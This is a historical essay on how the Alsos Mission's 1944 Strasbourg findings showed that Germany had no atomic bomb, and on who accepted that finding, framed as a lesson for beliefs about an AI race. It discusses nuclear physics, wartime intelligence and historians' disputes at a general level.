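# Belief in a race after the evidence against it: the Alsos findings of 1944 and the AI race

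## Why the Allies feared a German atomic bomb

The Alsos Mission was an Allied unit of soldiers and scientists that followed the armies into Europe from late 1943 to learn how far German atomic research had gone. In late 1944 its scientists read papers that German scientists had left behind in Strasbourg, and concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was years from having one. The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help, had begun largely from fear of a German bomb, but it kept its pace after this finding. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, found that the project's own intelligence staff had persuaded American leaders that no German bomb was coming, so a continued belief in a German lead cannot fully explain why the project did not slow down.

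The essay *Are you really in a race?* compares the Allies' fear of a German atomic bomb to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. It warns that Americans may one day rush to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, because they fear a Chinese project that does not exist.

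All three cases turn on a racing belief, the belief that a rival is pursuing the same decisive technology and may get there first. It joins four claims:

- the rival wants the technology;
- the rival is making an all-out effort to get it;
- the rival is ahead or close;
- winning would give the rival a decisive advantage.

Any one of these can be false while the others are true, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. In 1942 the Allies had fair evidence that Germans were interested in uranium, but very little about the scale of the work. Understanding why scale mattered so much requires some physics.

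### Why a bomb needs factories

An atom has a nucleus made of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, and atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with about 0.7 per cent of the lighter uranium-235. A neutron that strikes a uranium-235 nucleus can split it in two, a process called fission. The pieces have slightly less mass than the original, and the missing mass is released as energy. In *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, a talk to senior German research officials in February 1942, Werner Heisenberg put that energy at about 100 million times what a chemical reaction releases per atom.

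Fission also releases a few neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If each fission causes on average more than one other, the reaction grows by itself in what is called a chain reaction. Heisenberg explained the difficulty to his officials by comparing neutrons to a population, in which fission is a marriage that produces children and the capture of a neutron by uranium-238 is a death. In natural uranium the deaths far outnumber the births, and the population dies out. The average number of neutrons released per fission is fixed, so a physicist can only arrange for more fissions or fewer captures.

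Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235. In the nearly pure isotope, almost every neutron causes another fission unless it escapes through the surface, and a large enough lump releases its energy in a fraction of a second. But the two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so engineers have to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than 1 per cent. Each pass separates them only slightly and must be repeated a great many times.

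Slowing the neutrons down means fewer are lost, because uranium-238 captures slow neutrons less readily. This is the job of a moderator, a material whose light nuclei take energy from the neutrons without absorbing many of them. Suitable moderators include very pure graphite and heavy water, in which a heavier isotope of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. Uranium and a moderator in the right arrangement make a reactor, or "pile", which sustains a controlled chain reaction. Inside the reactor, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it without separating isotopes.

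Making either plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb takes industry on a huge scale. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) uses the American record to work out what a German bomb would have required. A reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6.3 kilograms. The Americans ran three 250-megawatt reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, where the contractor hired more than 94,000 people over the life of the project. Enrichment was harder still. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion and by the end of the war were using nearly 1 per cent of all American electricity. By mid-August 1945 they had produced enough uranium-235 for one bomb.

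Gifted physicists could therefore establish that a bomb was possible and tell engineers what to build while their country was still far from having one. An outsider who knew who the physicists were could infer little about whether anyone was building the plants.

### How the fear formed

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, and their former colleague Lise Meitner worked out the theory behind the result. By January 1939 physicists across the United States were discussing the discovery. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, so he immediately saw the danger of the discovery.

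Germany had long been the centre of world physics, and many of the people who later built the American bomb had trained there and knew their opponents personally. Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, toured American universities in the summer of 1939. Friends repeatedly urged him to stay, but he declined every offer. According to Houghton, most of them concluded that he was a nationalist who would serve his country in the coming war. The chemist Otto Hahn had already worked on poison gas for Germany in the First World War.

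On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, called for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". He suggested that a trusted person keep government departments informed, attend to the supply of uranium ore, and speed up university experiments with money from private donors. *Are you really in a race?* overstates this when it describes the letter as a call for a Manhattan Project. Einstein thought a bomb carried by boat might destroy a port but could prove too heavy for an aircraft. He mentioned Germany only in the last paragraph, where he wrote that the Germans had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines they had taken over, and that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist whose father was a senior diplomat, worked at the Berlin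 institute where scientists were repeating American experiments.

Roosevelt appointed an advisory committee, and the government's first grant was $6,000. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project from 1942, later estimated that the government had spent about $300,000 by November 1941. For more than two years, fear of Germany did not lead to a crash programme, an all-out, centrally funded effort to build a bomb as fast as possible.

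Warnings about German work continued to reach America in 1940 and 1941. Peter Debye, the Dutch director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, arrived in January 1940 and reported that he had lost control of his institute and that practically every German who knew anything about atomic physics was going in and out of it. In April 1941 the émigré physicist Rudolf Ladenburg passed on a message from Berlin, which the historian Mark Walker quotes in *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (2005). It said that many physicists under Heisenberg were working intensively on a uranium bomb, that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work, and that the Americans should hurry. Walker found no evidence in the German records that Heisenberg delayed the work. Szilard repeated the warning in a letter to a colleague two weeks later. In the line Walker quotes, Szilard mentioned the large team and the bomb but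 not the delay.

Alarm about a German bomb peaked in the summer of 1942, mostly because of developments in America. Over the preceding winter and spring, scientists at Berkeley had made progress in separating uranium-235. Others had lowered their estimate of how much of it a bomb would need, and raised their estimate of the bomb's force from 600 tons of explosive to 2,000. As Houghton argues, each success at home made a German success more credible. This reasoning was mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and acts as you do. It was a sound way to judge what German physicists could do, but it didn't show what they had done.

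### What each claim rested on in 1942

The best-supported claim was that the Germans wanted a bomb. Germany had banned uranium sales, and the German army had taken over Debye's institute just after the war began, as he reported. In 1940 a German officer looking for French physicists told an American military observer that Germany's own physicists were all busy with atomic research. Allied scientists also knew that Heisenberg and Weizsäcker had family ties to high officials. But all of this was equally consistent with an interest in reactors, which the German navy hoped to use to power ships.

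The Allies believed Germany was making an all-out effort to build a bomb, and their evidence was mainly about its capacity to do so. Germany had a strong chemical industry and excellent laboratories, and had captured others in Paris and Copenhagen. It held the Czech uranium mines and had seized about 1,200 tons of uranium ore in Belgium. It also controlled the Norsk Hydro works at Rjukan in Norway, the world's only large producer of heavy water. In December 1941 the American chemist Harold Urey reported from British sources that the Germans were using heavy hydrogen from Norway, which the physicist Arthur Compton took as proof that they were working on a reactor.

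Compton was right about the reactor, but the Norwegian plant produced little heavy water. It at first yielded some 10 kilograms a month, and Heisenberg had calculated that one reactor would need about five tonnes, so the first filling would have taken more than 40 years. Even the improved process the Germans later introduced, at 180 kilograms a month, would have taken more than two years.

The scientists assumed that Germany was making full use of its capacity, with its best people at work and the whole of German industry behind them. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), they held to this assumption unless the United States had positive knowledge to the contrary. Many also believed that a dictatorship would do such work faster than a democracy. There was some evidence against the assumption. In Britain, Rudolf Peierls and Klaus Fuchs surveyed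 recent German journals in August 1942 and found little to alarm them.

American estimates put the Germans anywhere from six months to two or three years ahead. These estimates rested mainly on the date of the discovery of fission in Berlin and on the assumption that the Germans had used the time since then well. On 1 June 1942 Szilard wrote to Compton with the one piece of apparent news. A friend had told him the previous September that, according to a traveller from Switzerland, the Germans had a chain reaction going. On 22 June Compton warned Vannevar Bush, who headed American war research, that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before any American bomb was expected. By 15 July he was writing of "apparently reliable information" that a German chain reaction worked, and guessing that it had been running for two or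 three months. If this was the traveller's story again, Compton was treating it as more certain six weeks after Szilard's letter, without any new evidence. No German reactor ever sustained a chain reaction.

**A German bomb would be decisive.** This claim followed from the physics and from what everyone knew of Hitler, so it didn't depend on intelligence reports. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, later wrote that Hitler would not have hesitated to use atomic bombs on England. Even a small chance of such an outcome seemed to justify a large effort, so weak evidence for the other three claims carried more weight. The Allies also feared lesser weapons. Compton thought the Germans might scatter radioactive material within months, and Samuel Goudsmit, later the chief scientist of the Alsos Mission, recalled that some project scientists sent their families out of Chicago because they expected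 such an attack at Christmas 1942.

### What Germany decided in 1942

German physicists knew of two routes to a bomb. In his February lecture Heisenberg told the officials that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive "of unimaginable force", and that a working reactor would produce a second explosive, the element now called plutonium. By then the army was losing interest. In December 1941, with the campaign in Russia going badly, an order had gone out to stop research that would not yield results in time for the war, and the army decided to hand the uranium work to the Reich Research Council, the civilian body that funded science.

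On 4 June 1942 Heisenberg spoke to Speer and a group of military commanders. He was sceptical about a bomb, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, and the idea lapsed. Speer offered to support a small reactor project as a possible source of electricity, according to Gottstein in an American Physical Society newsletter. A series of officials seems to have declined to enlarge a modest project, although according to some histories Hitler himself decided against the bomb.

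Germany did not pursue a bomb mainly because it would take too long. Heisenberg told an interviewer in 1967 that he and his colleagues knew they could not build one within two or three years, according to a transcript published by Stadt Haigerloch, the town where his last reactor experiment stood. They therefore "hesitated very much to ask for too much money", for fear of being ordered to build factories. The other reason was that Germany was short of raw materials and workers, and arms production had priority for both. *Are you really in a race?* adds that Heisenberg could not guarantee that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but the delay and shortages were sufficient reasons on their own.

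So German nuclear work stayed with small research groups. Popp and colleagues put the programme's total budget at about 10 million marks, or some $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, compared with $2 billion for the Manhattan Project. The V-2 rocket programme received 2 billion marks and used the forced labour of some 60,000 people, a third of whom died.

The scientists' own explanations call for caution. British officers held ten of them at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their reactions to the news of Hiroshima. According to Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Heisenberg said there that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men. Weizsäcker suggested that the physicists had not wanted to succeed, on principle. Hahn did not believe this, and Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, called it absurd. Heisenberg's remark is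 more believable than Weizsäcker's because it is consistent with the budget and does not make the scientists look better.

Historians still disagree about how hard the German physicists tried. Walker holds that they did as much as they could with the resources they had. Popp and colleagues reply that nobody in the German project worked out how a bomb would function, which Peierls and Otto Frisch had done in Britain in a few days in 1940, and that a bomb programme therefore never began. Both accounts agree that the German state never made the industrial effort, and this matters more to the question of the race than their dispute does. Popp and colleagues also judge that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach, and that a few plutonium bombs were barely conceivable if an aggressive project had started by about mid-1940. The Allies' fear is therefore easier to defend in 1940 than in 1942,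 though they had no way to know that Germany had missed that date.

The Allies were wrong to believe that Germany was ahead, but not far wrong in mid-1942, when the two sides were roughly level in reactor physics. Heisenberg and Robert Döpel in Leipzig, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago, each had a pile that multiplied neutrons but could not yet sustain a chain reaction. The Leipzig pile held about 140 kilograms of heavy water, and Fermi's some 32 tonnes of graphite. Fermi had a self-sustaining reactor by December, while the Germans were still trying to build one in the spring of 1945. The Americans pulled ahead because they put more effort into their project, and the Allies had known least about how much effort Germany was making. On 17 June 1942, thirteen days after Heisenberg's talk to Speer, Roosevelt authorized Bush to move the American project from experiment to production.

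## What Allied intelligence found, 1942 to 1945

British scientists were watching German physics two years before the Americans set up anything similar. The MAUD Committee, which advised the British government on uranium, first met in April 1940 and soon drew up a list of the Germans a bomb project would need. Houghton describes how the British then looked for those names in the lecture lists of German universities and in German journals obtained through neutral countries. A physicist who was still teaching his usual courses had probably not left for a secret laboratory.

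### British reports, 1942 to 1944

The most direct British evidence dates from June 1942. *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (Watson, 2018) describes how Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian scientist in Berlin who was spying for Britain, met a group of physicists at a restaurant within days of Heisenberg's talk to Speer. They told him that Germany would not try to build a bomb, and he passed this to the Norwegian resistance, one of his channels to London. The report was second-hand, but the British trusted Rosbaud. He was right, though he could not know whether Germany would later decide to build one.

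R. V. Jones, who ran a British office for scientific intelligence, drew on German journals that reached London that summer and contained papers on fission. According to their printed dates, the papers described work done in 1940 or 1941 but were submitted only between February and April 1942. Jones inferred that Germany had kept the research secret while it hoped for a bomb, then given up on the bomb and allowed publication. The dates match the German army's loss of interest that winter. But a government might also release such papers to make its enemies relax, and the journals contained nothing to show which explanation was right.

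Reports from Norway also suggested that Germany was not working on a bomb. Three German physicists, Karl Wirtz, Hans Suess and Hans Jensen, told the resistance so during visits to the heavy water plant near Rjukan. The Allies could not check this claim, which could have been meant to mislead them. A senior Norwegian at the plant gave stronger evidence, reporting that its heavy water was going to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. A reactor large enough to make plutonium for bombs would have needed tonnes of heavy water in one place, so deliveries to two places suggested laboratory experiments. This was a good inference about reactors, but enriching uranium takes no heavy water, so the deliveries could not show whether Germany was trying that route to a bomb.

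Through 1943 British codebreakers learned a great deal about German rockets, submarines and jet aircraft, but nothing about atomic weapons. This absence is weaker evidence than it looks, though Watson finds it revealing. Observers could watch rockets fly, as Houghton points out, whereas reactor experiments take place indoors. Charles Frank, who worked with Jones, recalled in an American Institute of Physics oral history that nuclear work was "not explicitly our problem" and that intelligence sources had no general order to send him material about it. But he spoke to the codebreakers' liaison man at least once a day, so a striking message would probably have reached him.

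By the end of 1943 the British had good grounds for thinking that Germany had no crash programme. Watson goes much further, claiming that Churchill's government knew for well over a year that there would be no German bomb and hid this from Washington. The British did not act as if they knew. Houghton, drawing on Jones's memoirs, writes that they had found German interest in uranium and heavy water but no link to a large industrial effort, and that they kept looking for one for the rest of the war. They also attacked the Norwegian plant. In November 1942 most of a glider-borne force died in a failed raid, and in February 1943 six Norwegian commandos blew up the equipment and half a ton of heavy water. Groves had pressed for action against the plant, so British fear was not the only reason for the raids, but London is unlikely to have risked these men against a programme it knew to be harmless.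 Preston (2017) places Allied certainty much later, shortly before Germany surrendered, and stresses how fragmentary each source was. For 1942 and 1943, that account fits the record better than Watson's.

Some of the British intelligence did reach Washington. In April 1943 London reported that the February raid had stopped the Norwegian plant for at least two years, and a day later cut the estimate to about twelve months. Both estimates were too long, because the Germans finished their repairs that same month. Little intelligence about Germany's progress toward a bomb seems to have reached Washington in 1942. Bush reported on 15 December that "almost no real information is available", and repeated the old guess that Germany might be six months or a year ahead. If Rosbaud's news had arrived, Bush either had not seen it or did not believe it.

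The Americans and British began exchanging intelligence regularly in January 1944. Two of Groves's intelligence officers, Robert Furman and Horace Calvert, went to London to meet Michael Perrin, who administered the British bomb project, and Eric Welsh, the intelligence officer who had handled Norway. Calvert stayed on to work in the British atomic office.

Earlier sharing might have changed less than Watson supposes. Roosevelt approved the move to production on 17 June 1942, about a week after Rosbaud heard the news in Berlin, though Watson writes that the United States had not yet launched its bomb programme that summer. The Americans also already had some of Jones's evidence, the German papers on atomic physics and isotope separation. They noticed that American censors would have stopped such articles and concluded that Germany had published them as a trick. In a passage that the Nuclear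 Museum quotes, Groves defended the assumption of an all-out German effort, recalling that any other "would have been unsound and dangerous".

### American searches before Strasbourg

In the summer of 1942 Bush tried to find German bomb factories by looking for large additions to power stations. He had given up by late September. The Germans had enlarged many stations, but none by enough to suggest a bomb factory. Bush did not count this as evidence that no factory existed, because one could draw on the existing grid. Figures in Popp and colleagues support his reasoning. At its height, Oak Ridge used electricity equal to about 3 per cent of German output in 1943, an amount a large grid could have supplied without a conspicuous new power station.

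People who had met the German physicists gave Furman and his colleagues mixed evidence. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr reached America in December 1943 and told Furman about Heisenberg's visit to him in Copenhagen in September 1941. In a letter he drafted after the war but never sent, Bohr recalled a firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. If he told Furman the same, as Houghton assumes, the best-placed witness so far gave him misleading information that was more than two years old.

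In the spring of 1944 Paul Scherrer, a Swiss physicist and old friend of Heisenberg's, told the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, that German physicists were leaving the bombed cities and that a new laboratory was being built near Hechingen, in the south-west. In June the Italian physicist Gian Carlo Wick showed an OSS agent a letter in which Heisenberg wrote that his laboratory had moved to a "woody region" in the south. Neither man knew how far the work had got. But the reports fitted a small effort better than a large one, because nobody could have moved a plant the size of Oak Ridge to a village.

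The Alsos Mission's first months in Italy produced only hearsay. A Naples physicist said a colleague in Rome had told him in June 1943 that the Germans had tried and failed to make a nuclear explosive. James Fisk, the only Alsos scientist in Italy whom Groves's staff had fully briefed, warned that his informants were not first-rate and knew little about German research.

In Paris on 25 August 1944, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who commanded Alsos, found Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the leading French nuclear physicist. Joliot-Curie said that the Germans had made little progress with uranium and were not close to a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, judged that Joliot-Curie knew nothing of what was happening inside Germany. But Joliot-Curie did know who had used his laboratory. Erich Schumann and Kurt Diebner, two leaders of German army research, had wanted to take away his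 cyclotron, a particle accelerator, but had left it in Paris and sent physicists to work there. Groves took this as proof that a German programme existed. It was fair evidence of research, but a country close to a bomb would have had little need to use a French cyclotron.

Alsos made its most alarming discovery of the autumn in Brussels. In September an official of Union Minière, the Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo, told Alsos that Germany had bought less than a ton of refined uranium a month before the war. Orders rose steeply after June 1940, and the company had since shipped more than 1,000 tons. That much natural uranium contains up to seven tons of uranium-235, and the first American uranium bomb used about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium. Germany therefore had enough uranium for scores of bombs, if it had the factories to enrich it.

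Seven months later, in April 1945, Alsos learned what had become of the uranium when an Anglo-American party found about 1,100 tons of ore near Stassfurt, in central Germany. The ore was in barrels that had obviously stood in sheds for a long time, and many had broken open, so the party had to repack their contents in paper bags. Germany had seized far more uranium than its physicists ever used, so the amount shipped had been a poor guide to the size of the project.

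### The Strasbourg papers

Several clues led Alsos to Strasbourg, in Alsace, where the Germans had set up a model university. Its catalogue named three nuclear physicists on the mission's target list: Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Rudolf Fleischmann and Werner Maurer. Dutch scientists at the Philips laboratory in Eindhoven said that Philips had built special equipment for atomic research and shipped it to Strasbourg.

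Pash entered the city with two agents on 25 November 1944 and found the scientists' homes empty. The next day he bluffed the director of the city hospital into showing him an atomic laboratory, though Pash had no firm reason to think one existed. Fleischmann and five other scientists were hiding there in medical clothing. Weizsäcker had already left. The prisoners told the Americans almost nothing, but by then Pash and Furman were collecting thousands of documents from offices, laboratories and houses.

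The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* gives the usual date for Goudsmit's conclusion, "by November 1944", which is slightly too early. Fighting around the city delayed him, and he arrived on 3 December with Fred Wardenberg, a chemist. On 10 December he wrote to his wife of the operation's "unsuspected success", so he must have formed his view during the week between.

Most of the papers were not secret. Goudsmit described them as "just the usual gossip between colleagues, here and there a minor indiscretion", much like the notes he and his friends sent one another in America. But one sheet had the letterhead of Heisenberg's institute, with its new address and telephone number in Hechingen, and others pointed to Otto Hahn's laboratory in Tailfingen and to work at Stadtilm, Bisingen and Haigerloch.

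The letters were more valuable for what they revealed about German progress. A bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. The German scientists had great trouble separating uranium isotopes and had produced no useful amount of uranium-235. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, German physicists remained pessimistic about separating isotopes on a large scale and treated their small experiments as a very long-term prospect.

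The evidence on plutonium was less direct, because it concerned the reactor needed to make it. As late as August 1944 the Germans were still at an early stage of their reactor experiments, with no settled design and no self-sustaining chain reaction. They had not yet run into the problems that Fermi's team had solved before its reactor would work, such as graphite with impurities that were too slight for chemical tests to detect but absorbed too many neutrons. A group that has not met such problems is some way from a working reactor, and without one it cannot make plutonium in quantity. A physicist could therefore rule out a German stock of plutonium from letters about reactor design.

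Fermi's reactor first ran in December 1942, and the Americans exploded their first test bomb two years and seven months later, in July 1945. Germany still had no reactor in August 1944, so at that pace it could not have had a plutonium bomb before the spring of 1947. Goudsmit judged that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940, before any large-scale work began.

These papers were much stronger evidence than the British had had in 1942, mainly because nobody had written the letters for the Allies to read. A government can plant a rumour or release a journal article. Planting thousands of papers with consistent technical details in the offices and homes of one city would have been far harder, and the Germans would have needed to know that Alsos was coming.

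The Strasbourg papers were limited evidence because they came largely from one circle of physicists. They showed that German leaders had given the work a high priority and that the army was taking part, so the army might have had its own project that these physicists knew nothing about. Goudsmit, a well-known nuclear physicist, likewise knew nothing about the progress of the American bomb, which was one reason Groves's staff wanted him for a mission that might end in capture. A German who stole his letters would have learned nothing about the Manhattan Project. The papers came close to proving that Germany's leading physicists had no atomic bomb, and made it very likely that Germany as a whole had none, though Goudsmit later wrote that they "proved definitely that Germany had no atomic bomb".

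### Moe Berg in Zurich

Two weeks later the OSS had a chance to observe Heisenberg in person. Scherrer had invited him to lecture in Zurich on 18 December, and the agency sent Moe Berg, a former professional baseball catcher who spoke several languages and had taught himself some quantum physics. Wick had shown Heisenberg's letter to Berg in Rome. Berg sat in the audience posing as a graduate student, with a pistol in his pocket. Furman had told him to kill Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb.

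Heisenberg lectured on S-matrix theory, a method for describing how particles scatter off one another. The subject had nothing to do with bombs, and Berg did not know enough physics to follow it. At dinner afterwards, Berg heard him say that the war was nearly over and that Germany would almost certainly lose. The two men then walked back to their lodgings, talking about Heisenberg's research, and Berg decided that there was no German bomb to fear.

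Houghton overstates what this evening showed in writing that it permanently removed any remaining doubt. The choice of subject meant little, because a physicist with a secret weapon would be unlikely to lecture on it in a neutral city. The remark about losing the war is better evidence, since a man who expected a decisive weapon within months would have had some reason for hope. Even so, it was one guest's impression of another man's mood, and it agreed with the Strasbourg papers without adding much to them.

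### What Alsos found inside Germany

From March 1945 Alsos could inspect laboratories as well as letters. In Heidelberg Walther Bothe, one of Germany's best experimental physicists, showed Goudsmit his wartime papers and the only working cyclotron in Germany, at a time when the United States had about twenty. Bothe said the whole German effort consisted of his own group, Heisenberg with ten physicists, Robert Döpel in Leipzig with his wife's help, a man in southern Germany with two assistants, and another in Vienna with five colleagues. Apart from Bothe's group, that comes to 22 people, compared with a Manhattan Project workforce that had peaked at about 125,000.

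Bothe also spoke of a shortage of heavy water, which the Allies had helped to cause. American bombers had hit the Norwegian plant in November 1943, and in February 1944 a Norwegian saboteur had sunk the ferry carrying its remaining stock towards Germany. The state of the German project in 1945 was therefore partly a result of Allied attacks, and not only of how hard the Germans had tried.

Bothe's list left out the army's laboratory at Stadtilm, in Thuringia, where Diebner worked. If the army had a bomb project that the academic physicists knew nothing about, this was the most likely place to find it. Alsos arrived in the first week of April. The Germans had dug a pit in the cellar of an old schoolhouse for a reactor of uranium oxide blocks surrounded by heavy water. Goudsmit compared the whole operation to that of "a rather poor university". The Gestapo had removed Diebner, his materials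 and his research papers two days before Alsos arrived, so the search was incomplete until Alsos caught him near Munich on 2 May.

Pash reached Haigerloch on 23 April. The last large German reactor experiment was in a cave in an 80-foot cliff, hidden from aircraft and safe from bombs. The scientists had removed the uranium and buried it in a field, and had hidden the heavy water in steel barrels in an old mill. Karl Wirtz, who had talked to the Norwegian resistance in 1942, eventually led the Allies to both. British and American specialists measured the reactor and found, without having to rely on a German scientist's word, that it was "simply not big enough" to sustain a chain reaction.

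Hahn handed over his secret reports, and Goudsmit recovered Weizsäcker's from a sealed metal drum in a cesspool behind Weizsäcker's house. Alsos collected about 400 secret reports in all. Popp and colleagues, who have spent years disputing other historians' readings of this material, regard it as beyond question that the mission found no trace of even a preliminary stage of bomb development.

### Farm Hall

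The Farm Hall recordings are the best evidence of what the Germans understood. They came too late to affect any wartime decision, since the conversations about the bomb took place after Hiroshima. The British government kept the transcripts secret until 1992. The New York Review of Books published an edited version that year and noted that the Germans' own explanations had until then all come from possibly self-serving accounts written well after the events.

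On the evening of 6 August 1945, Heisenberg at first doubted that the Americans had built an atomic bomb. He then told Hahn that such a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, many times the true amount. About a week later he gave his colleagues a much better account of how the bomb might work. Walker calls the first answer a temporary confusion. Popp and colleagues say the transcripts reveal an "almost unbelievable, yet undeniable, ignorance" of nuclear weapons. On either reading, Heisenberg, whom the others accepted as their intellectual leader, had no worked-out bomb design in mind that evening, which is hard to reconcile with a project close to success.

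The prisoners also included Diebner and Walther Gerlach, who had coordinated German nuclear research late in the war. A secret bomb project would very probably have involved one or both of them.

Another exchange shows why the recordings are more reliable than later memories. Heisenberg told the others that he had once heard a story from an official about an American uranium bomb and, when asked at the time whether it was possible, had replied "with complete conviction" that it was not. Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013), a post by the historian Alex Wellerstein, points out that in a later telling, after he had seen that such a bomb was possible, Heisenberg said he had answered that it was "absolutely possible".

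### Later claims that Germany built a bomb

Some writers still argue that Germany got much further than Alsos found. In *Hitlers Bombe*, the German historian Rainer Karlsch used newly available documents from Moscow to argue that a German team had developed and tested nuclear devices near the end of the war. Popp and colleagues reply that the devices he describes depend on inertial fusion, in which light nuclei are squeezed together so hard and fast that they join before the material flies apart. They call such bombs impossible. If they are right, documents might show that somebody hoped to build one, but not that Germany had one.

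*Forgotten Creators of the German Atomic Bomb* (Rider 2025) argues that there was a German bomb. It is supported in part by a large collection of Allied papers, the Rider Institute's *Advanced Creations in Nuclear Engineering* (2025). The collection's section on Allied belief in German nuclear weapons reproduces a January 1945 request from Groves for more staff and equipment for the scientific mission, a list from the same month of German plants doing secret work, and two letters of early 1945 from Philip Morrison, a Manhattan Project physicist. These papers are good evidence that Americans kept investigating after Strasbourg, but they do little to show that a German bomb existed. People also investigate things that turn out not to exist, and by 1945 Groves had further reasons to want German uranium and scientists in American hands.

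Wellerstein discussed claims of this kind in *Bad history meets bad journalism* (Restricted Data, 2015), ten years before Rider's work appeared. He wrote that they range from the idea that Germany got further than most people think to the idea that America stole its bomb from the Germans. He expected the archives to hold more surprises about the German programme, but wrote that "big claims need big evidence".

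Evidence of a German fission bomb would have to include a source of uranium-235 or plutonium. Germany might have managed with plants smaller and cruder than Oak Ridge or Hanford, but it would still have needed factories and a large workforce. Alsos found a reactor too small to sustain a chain reaction, and most of the Belgian uranium still in its barrels.

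## Who accepted the finding, who doubted it and who was not told

People who still feared a German bomb after Strasbourg may have heard Goudsmit's conclusion and rejected it, accepted it as probably right but allowed some chance that it was wrong, or never heard it and so gone on believing whatever they had believed in 1942. Disbelief, residual doubt and ignorance have different causes and leave different evidence, but the common story, in which Allied scientists simply went on thinking that Germany was ahead, does not distinguish them.

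Some of the disagreement over dates also comes from confusing certainty with belief. Preston writes that the Allies did not know there was no threat until shortly before Germany surrendered. This is right about certainty, because Alsos reached the last laboratories only in April 1945 and captured Heisenberg on 3 May. But people form beliefs, and act on them, well before they are certain. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, describes the growth of Allied knowledge as "not an abrupt shift, but a gradual one".

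### Goudsmit, Pash and Bush

Goudsmit's belief in the finding is the easiest to put a date on. On 10 December 1944 he hinted in a letter to his wife that the success at Strasbourg would mean a "short trip home". He thought he might be back "just around X-mas", perhaps as soon as the letter reached her. He would hardly have expected this if he had thought the mission's main question was still open.

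Goudsmit wrote this letter in December 1944 only to tell his family when to expect him, which makes it better evidence than the book he published in 1947. Walker, in an article for the American Institute of Physics (AIP), called the book a "heroic account". Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* describes Goudsmit's argument that the Germans had failed because they did not understand the physics. That argument gave him a reason to remember the Strasbourg papers as conclusive.

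Pash had no doubts either, but he was a counterintelligence officer, not a physicist, and was relying on Goudsmit's reading. Before the war he had taught and coached baseball at a Los Angeles high school. In his memoirs he recalled driving with Goudsmit to the Allied headquarters at Vittel, in eastern France, and thinking that every leader "in the know would sleep more comfortably".

Vannevar Bush, who was on a short visit to Europe, came to Vittel to meet them. The first news he had received from Strasbourg was that the German scientists had escaped. Goudsmit explained what was in the papers and answered his questions. Bush accepted the conclusion, though two years earlier he had thought that Germany might be ahead.

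Bush soon had to give advice based on his new belief. In Paris he met General Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff, who outlined the plan for the rest of the war. Smith asked whether he should press Eisenhower to attack sooner and accept heavier casualties to end the war before Germany could use an atomic bomb. According to Houghton, Bush replied that Eisenhower "could take a couple more years, if necessary".

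The exact words are from a memoir that Bush published in 1970, and he may have improved them. The estimate was reasonable, since two years was about the most that the Strasbourg papers supported. The advice also carried a heavy risk, because if Bush was wrong, Germany might use an atomic bomb against Allied armies or cities. Someone with serious doubts would have had strong reason to recommend haste.

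It is harder to tell what Smith believed. He had known about the hunt for German uranium since at least 18 September, when he met Pash and Furman to plan the recovery of ore from Belgium. His question shows that he still thought a German bomb possible enough to discuss sacrificing soldiers' lives to prevent it. Houghton's account of the meeting ends with Bush's answer, so it is unclear whether Smith shared Bush's confidence or deferred to him.

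### What Groves believed

Groves was late to hear the good news from Strasbourg. On 29 November Furman passed him a message that "friends there have departed", meaning that the German scientists had fled, but Pash had already caught six of them. Groves never saw the papers, and relied on Goudsmit, Pash and Bush to explain them.

On 8 January 1945 W. A. Shurcliff and Paul Fine sent Furman, on Groves's staff, another brief appraisal of German atomic work and of the Strasbourg mission. *Forgotten Creators* (Rider Institute, 2025) reproduces it. Even so, only a handful of people had judged the evidence for themselves. Pash, Bush and Groves all depended heavily on one physicist's reading of other physicists' letters, so their agreement should not be counted as three separate opinions.

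On 16 March 1945, Groves wrote to General Clayton Bissell, the head of army intelligence, that the Strasbourg material was the most complete and dependable information yet obtained on the German effort. He added, "Fortunately, it tends to confirm our conclusion that the Germans are now behind us."

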